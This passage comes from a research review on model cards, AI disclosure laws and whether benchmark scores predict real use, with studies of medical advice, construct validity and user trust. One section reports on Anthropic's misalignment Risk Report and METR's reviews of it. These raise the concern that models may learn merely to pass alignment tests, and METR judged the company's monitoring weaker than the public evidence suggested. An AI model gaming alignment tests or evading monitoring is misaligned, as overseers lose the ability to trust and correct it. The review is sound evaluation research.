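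Jung and colleagues built a tool in which people select the topics that matter to them, give some topics more weight, and see how the ranking of models changes. They asked ten practitioners to use it to choose one of ten models for a job such as customer service or tutoring. One participant had considered Claude Opus the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better on the topics they selected. Another ignored a model's 100% win rate because it was based on very few votes.

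Participants appeared to think carefully about the results, and one reported choosing with more confidence. But the researchers did not have anyone use an ordinary leaderboard for comparison, or measure whether the chosen models did the job better. Many of the experiments with explanations found that confidence can rise without any improvement in decisions. Jung and colleagues also warn that users may choose criteria that are too narrow or reflect their organisation's biases. A team that already favours one supplier could keep adjusting the weights until that supplier ranks first.

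### Decisions with and without a card

Interactive documentation could also help people who find an ordinary card too technical. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) designed cards that let readers explore the information and try the model. Thirty participants thought aloud while using different versions of standard and interactive cards. The researchers drew on their comments to write design guidelines on matters such as how much guidance readers need and how to encourage healthy scepticism. Such comments can show what readers like or find confusing, but not whether they judge a model more accurately afterwards, so Zhang and colleagues overstate the result when they cite this work as having shown that interactive cards improve understanding.

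No published experiment seems to have tested whether people choose or use models better with a card than without one. Liang and colleagues came closest when they added detailed cards to 42 models and found a moderate association with higher downloads. More downloads would suggest that cards attract people, but can't show whether those people picked a suitable model.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether model cards help people choose the right classifier. They could ask bank employees to choose between two classifiers, one of which is more accurate overall but makes more errors on the bank's own type of customer. Half the employees, chosen at random, would get cards with error rates by customer type. The researchers would then count how many in each group chose the classifier that makes fewer errors on the bank's customers. They could also record who opened the card, since a useful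 card can fail because nobody reads it.

### Whether outsiders can check

Anyone with the right test data can check the scores of an open-weight model. With a closed model, outsiders can usually test only the version on sale, and the developer may have published results for a different one. Sadeghi and colleagues recount that the version of Llama 4 Meta submitted to the leaderboard now called Arena differed substantially from the one it released.

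Claims about serious risks are harder to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that others could clearly confirm or refute. Companies publish results from alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the model to pass the tests.

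Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, partly addresses this complaint. The 186-page report sets out the argument about misalignment as numbered claims, for example that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists reasons why the argument might be wrong. But a claim that something is "somewhat unlikely" is hard to refute, and the public version has redactions.

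In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI systems. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, even if every statement in that version was true.

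Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's report, so they could not check the data behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept their conclusions. Readers still have to rely on the reviewers' account of what the withheld examples contained.

METR has also reviewed what Anthropic published about the risk of AI speeding up AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that a February report did not adequately support its conclusion on this risk, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. For the August report, METR had access to extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed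 the company's early-warning threshold.

The terms of that last review let Anthropic redact non-public information but allowed METR to disclose whether its findings depended on anything redacted. This compromise is useful because readers can learn whether a conclusion rests on evidence they can't see. However, few models get this kind of scrutiny, and these reviews concern catastrophic risks, so a loan officer couldn't use them to find out how often a model misjudges self-employed applicants.

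### What the law requires

Some developers are now legally required to disclose information, but often only to a regulator or a business customer. The table lists the main duties.

| Law | To users and the public | To business customers | To regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Summary of training data | Capabilities and limitations, for firms building on the model | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents for the riskiest models |
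| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions, from the organisation using it | Instructions, including accuracy and known risks | Technical documentation |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | No separate documents | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework | No separate documents | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

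Most models on Hugging Face fall outside the strictest of these rules. Chae and colleagues note that the duties to disclose safety risks apply mainly to models trained with enormous amounts of computation, above $10^{25}$ operations in the EU and $10^{26}$ in California. The EU also exempts many open-source models from having to supply technical documentation to regulators and to firms that build on the models. The two American laws focus on catastrophic risks, and neither requires developers to publish how often their models are wrong on ordinary tasks.

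Mamirov and colleagues based their scoring partly on the EU's list of documentation for high-risk systems. Suppliers have to keep this documentation for the authorities but need not publish it, so a low score in the audit doesn't mean a developer has broken the law.

The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closest to what Mitchell and colleagues proposed, but they start later than those for general-purpose models. They cover systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so they would apply to the loan officer's classifier if the bank were in the EU. The supplier would have to tell the bank how accurate the classifier is, which known circumstances could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The bank would have to assign competent, trained people to oversee the classifier, but the Act doesn't specify how the bank should present the accuracy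 figures to them. If the bank refused an applicant because of the classifier's output, the applicant could ask the bank to explain the classifier's role in the decision.

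## Whether benchmark results predict performance in use

An accuracy figure helps the loan officer only if it holds for the applications she reviews. It may not hold if her applicants differ from those in the test, or if the test left out part of the job. Tests of language models, for example, usually leave out the person using the model.

### Medical advice for people at home

Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether such models help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four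 other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

The 1,298 participants, all UK adults, each imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. Participants then chose a course of action and named the medical conditions they had considered.

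| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People without the models | a little under half | about 43% |

The estimate of "a little under half" follows from the finding that people without the models had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models therefore seem to have made people worse at identifying what might be wrong, but they made no significant difference to what people decided to do. Even on their own, the models chose the right course of action only slightly more than half the time, so their exam scores overstated their ability at this part of the task.

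The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with about 95% when they had the full scenario. People then left many of these correct suggestions out of their answers. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

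Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those people mentioned further symptoms later. Someone with a headache may not know to mention how suddenly it started. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

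### Exam questions and simulated patients

The researchers then checked whether benchmark scores would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score with how well people did when they used that model on the matching scenario. The two were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

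Simulated patients did not predict the results well either. In 300 conversations, a second language model played the patient and answered the same two questions as the human participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their answers also varied much less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never.

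When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, people did only 2 to 3 points better on the course of action. If the simulation had predicted the difference perfectly, people would also have done 10 points better. For naming conditions, the simulated scores had no detectable relationship with people's scores. These estimates are imprecise because each rests on only ten scenarios.

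The experiment gives strong evidence that a high exam score doesn't guarantee that a model will help its users, but it included only three models, so it gives much weaker evidence about whether exam scores can help someone choose between models. The participants also weren't ill. A person in real pain might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to type a clear message.

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models were old by the time the paper appeared. A newer model that asks better questions might get some of the information people leave out. It would help less with the second problem, people's failure to pick out the right suggestion, unless it also presented its conclusions more clearly. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would benefit.

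No one seems to have repeated the experiment with people and newer models. The nearest work is *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), which used GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 models to re-examine a different study. The models were 6.4 percentage points better at judging how urgently a patient needed care when the messages read like a patient's than when the questions followed an exam format. An artificial test can therefore understate a model's ability as well as overstate it. But this work had no human participants, so it can't show whether people now benefit more from using the models.

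### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

A licensing exam may be a good test of medical knowledge but a poor test of the ability to advise a worried patient. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They have long had to consider it because they study things they can't observe directly, such as personality traits.

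One benchmark for language models, taken from civil service exams, is supposed to measure logical reasoning. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated what its questions require and found that the questions also draw considerably on most of the other abilities in the study. A model could therefore fail a question because it lacked a fact, and a reader would conclude that it reasoned badly. The researchers also found that three benchmarks of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty in that skill, so these benchmarks could not distinguish well between models that were fairly good at it and those that were very good.

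Researchers can try to measure construct validity by looking at many benchmarks together. If a model has a general ability to reason, it should do well on most tests that need reasoning, even if each test has its own flaws. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compares two existing ways to estimate such abilities and finds a fault in each.

The first method, from psychology, looks for a small number of hidden abilities that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. With language models, it tends to find one dominant "ability" that is largely a stand-in for the model's size. Someone who gave a set of school tests to children aged 5 to 15 would likewise find a single dominant talent that was mostly age. The second method, from computer science, uses the regular relationship between a model's size and its performance. It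 treats benchmark scores as if they contained no measurement error, so its results also reflect the quirks of the particular tests.

Kearns combines the two methods by assuming that an AI system's size influences its abilities, that its abilities influence its scores, and that each score also contains some error. The combined method fitted results from a public leaderboard better than the psychologists' method did, after allowing for complexity. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis more accurately than the computer scientists' method did.

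This is useful progress, but it still predicted performance only on benchmark tasks. If every medical benchmark gives the model a complete description of the patient, pooling the benchmarks will more precisely estimate how well the model does with a complete description, but won't show how well it does when a patient forgets to mention the main symptom.

### How people extrapolate from what they have seen

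Many people ignore benchmarks and judge a model by trying it. They have to guess how it will do on other tasks, which is difficult because models don't fail where people would. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 tasks.

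For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. When people did change their estimate, they followed sensible rules that often fail for language models. For example, people who saw a model answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B got the economics question right and the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly worked out which position one football player ended up in, but failed on an almost identical question about another player.

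Such mistakes can make a better model more dangerous. Vafa and colleagues define a model's performance in use as

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\,t(x, f(x))$$

where $f$ is the model, $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of its work that consists of question $x$, and $t$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An ordinary benchmark fixes the questions in advance. Here people choose them, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do.

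Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. People realise this and give it ten arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. A second model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus, but not basic calculus. People assume it can do all mathematics and give it ten questions on each of the three, so it gets 20 right and ten wrong. The second model can do everything the first can and more, but its accuracy in use is 67%, compared with 100% for the first. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, people would have been better off with the first model.

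To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict how people revise their estimates, then compared its predictions with the answers of eight language models. Their score rewards people for being confident about right answers and doubtful about wrong ones:

$$y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if wrong, $b$ is the person's estimated chance that it is right, and $\alpha$ is how much more a wrong answer matters. The researchers then divide by the highest possible total, so the final score is between 0 and 1. A large $\alpha$ represents a cautious person who uses the model only when almost certain it will be right. The table shows three of the eight models.

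| Model | Used when at least 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models when mistakes had minor consequences and the worst when they had very serious ones. The researchers conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the cases people choose to give them.

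The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The score in the last column puts almost all its weight on wrong answers, so it roughly measures how much people doubted the answers that a model got wrong. The figures imply that people gave GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca's about 61%. This difference is tiny and was estimated from 500 pairs of questions. The score is also divided by the highest possible total, which removes the effect of how many answers were wrong, and the more capable model should have had fewer. No one in the study chose which questions to give a model.

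The results support the more modest conclusion that people could not predict GPT-4's failures any better than those of much weaker models. As models improve, users will see fewer errors but won't necessarily get better at predicting the ones that remain.

### How quickly people learn from results

People can correct a bad guess about how well an AI system will perform by watching its results. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how fast this happens. For this Delft University of Technology study, they had 240 US adults work with one AI assistant on three tasks of ten cases each, in varying order. They scripted the assistant to be right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about pictures. For each case, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. Participants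 then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next case right.

The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence. In their version, after the $t$-th case a person should change her estimate by

$$\frac{x_t - b_{t-1}}{n_0 + t}$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, $b_{t-1}$ is the estimate that Bayes' rule would have given before that case, and $n_0$ shows how firmly the person held her first opinion. The researchers worked out $n_0$ by asking people beforehand how much one right or wrong answer would change their minds.

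Participants adjusted their confidence in the right direction, but only about half as far (0.52) as Bayes' rule prescribes. For example, someone might start out 70% confident in the AI's grammar, as firmly as if she had already seen nine cases. If the AI then got three of ten right, Bayes' rule would lower her confidence to 49%. Moving half as far would leave her at about 60%, twice the AI's real accuracy of 30%.

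Some of the shortfall may come from measurement error. People give only rough answers about how they would react to one result, and random error in estimating the prescribed step makes them look slower to learn than they are. People can also react strongly to results when someone adds them up. In the speed-dating experiments, participants gave a lot of weight to a score from only 20 cases. A running total on the screen might therefore help people who learn slowly from one result at a time.

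Participants also carried their opinions from one task to the next. Someone who ended a task 10 points more confident in the AI began the next one about 3 points more confident. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a mistake, because a perfectly rational user would start afresh with an unrelated task. That standard seems too strict for real systems. Stronger language models tend to be better at many things, so a model that writes well is more likely to be good at planning a trip than one that writes poorly. But the carry-over can mislead users when a system is much better at one task than another. People relied on the AI more when they thought it was accurate, so a user impressed by its answers about pictures could start by accepting too many of its grammar corrections.

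### A sepsis warning system at a new hospital

A published result can also fail to hold at a new site, even when the task is the same. Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

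*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Its AUC was 0.63. At a typical alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Warnings are most useful for patients with sepsis whom clinicians have not given antibiotics in time, and the model flagged only 183 such cases.

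Epic's figure may have been right for the places where Epic measured it. Hospitals differ in their patients, in how early doctors order tests and in how they decide that a patient has sepsis, and any of these can change the AUC. For the same reason, results from one medical centre can't show how the model performed everywhere else. But hospitals can run a model on records of their past patients and count the cases it misses before they start using it.

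### Forecasting success on a new task

Users of general-purpose language models often have no such records, because they keep giving the models new kinds of work. Zhou and colleagues have the most promising answer to this problem. They describe tasks and models on the same scales, so that anyone can compare what a task demands with what a model can do. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model rates each test question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social sciences and the sheer amount of work involved. Each rating runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more.
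2. The researchers run the AI system on 16,108 rated questions from 20 benchmarks. For each scale, they find the level of demand at which the system succeeds half the time. That level is its ability.
3. They train a simple program to predict from the ratings, plus a measure of how easy a question is to guess, whether the system will answer correctly.
4. For a new question, they obtain the ratings and the program gives a probability of success.

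In the researchers' illustration, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale, where its ability is only 2. Unlike an average score, the profile gives a reason for the forecast and allows forecasts for individual questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but a forecast based on that score alone would be the same for the easiest problem and the hardest.

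The researchers tested the forecasts on 15 language models. The table shows averages that give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Questions to predict | AUC | Typical gap between forecast and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

Here the AUC is the chance that a question the model gets right has a higher forecast than one it gets wrong. Someone who knew only the model's average accuracy would score 0.5. A much larger program, trained on the text of the questions, did as well as the forecasts based on ratings on familiar tasks but worse on new ones, so the ratings seem to capture something general about why questions are hard.

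These are good results, and unlike most disclosures, they give a well-founded estimate for the user's particular question. In principle, a chatbot could display this estimate as a confidence score or use it to pass difficult questions to a stronger model. But the forecasts got worse on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models, whose AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.11. The researchers attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models to fail. Today's models are stronger than those tested, which included GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, so the shortage will be greater for them unless someone adds harder questions.

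The work on the ADeLe method appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to the University of Cambridge's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the method also helps explain why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason, since their tests demand very different levels of the same abilities. Microsoft's *ADeLe* presents the method as a way to predict performance on new tasks and link those predictions to a model's strengths and weaknesses.

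The forecasts still concern a model that answers a written question by itself. Applied to the ten medical scenarios, the method could at best have forecast the models' 95% success rate at naming a relevant condition, not the rate of about a third for the people who used them. To forecast the people's rate, researchers would also have to rate how hard it is for a patient to describe the problem and recognise the right answer. The existing questions are a poor starting point because only about 300 of the 16,108 require enough understanding of other people's minds to test that ability well.
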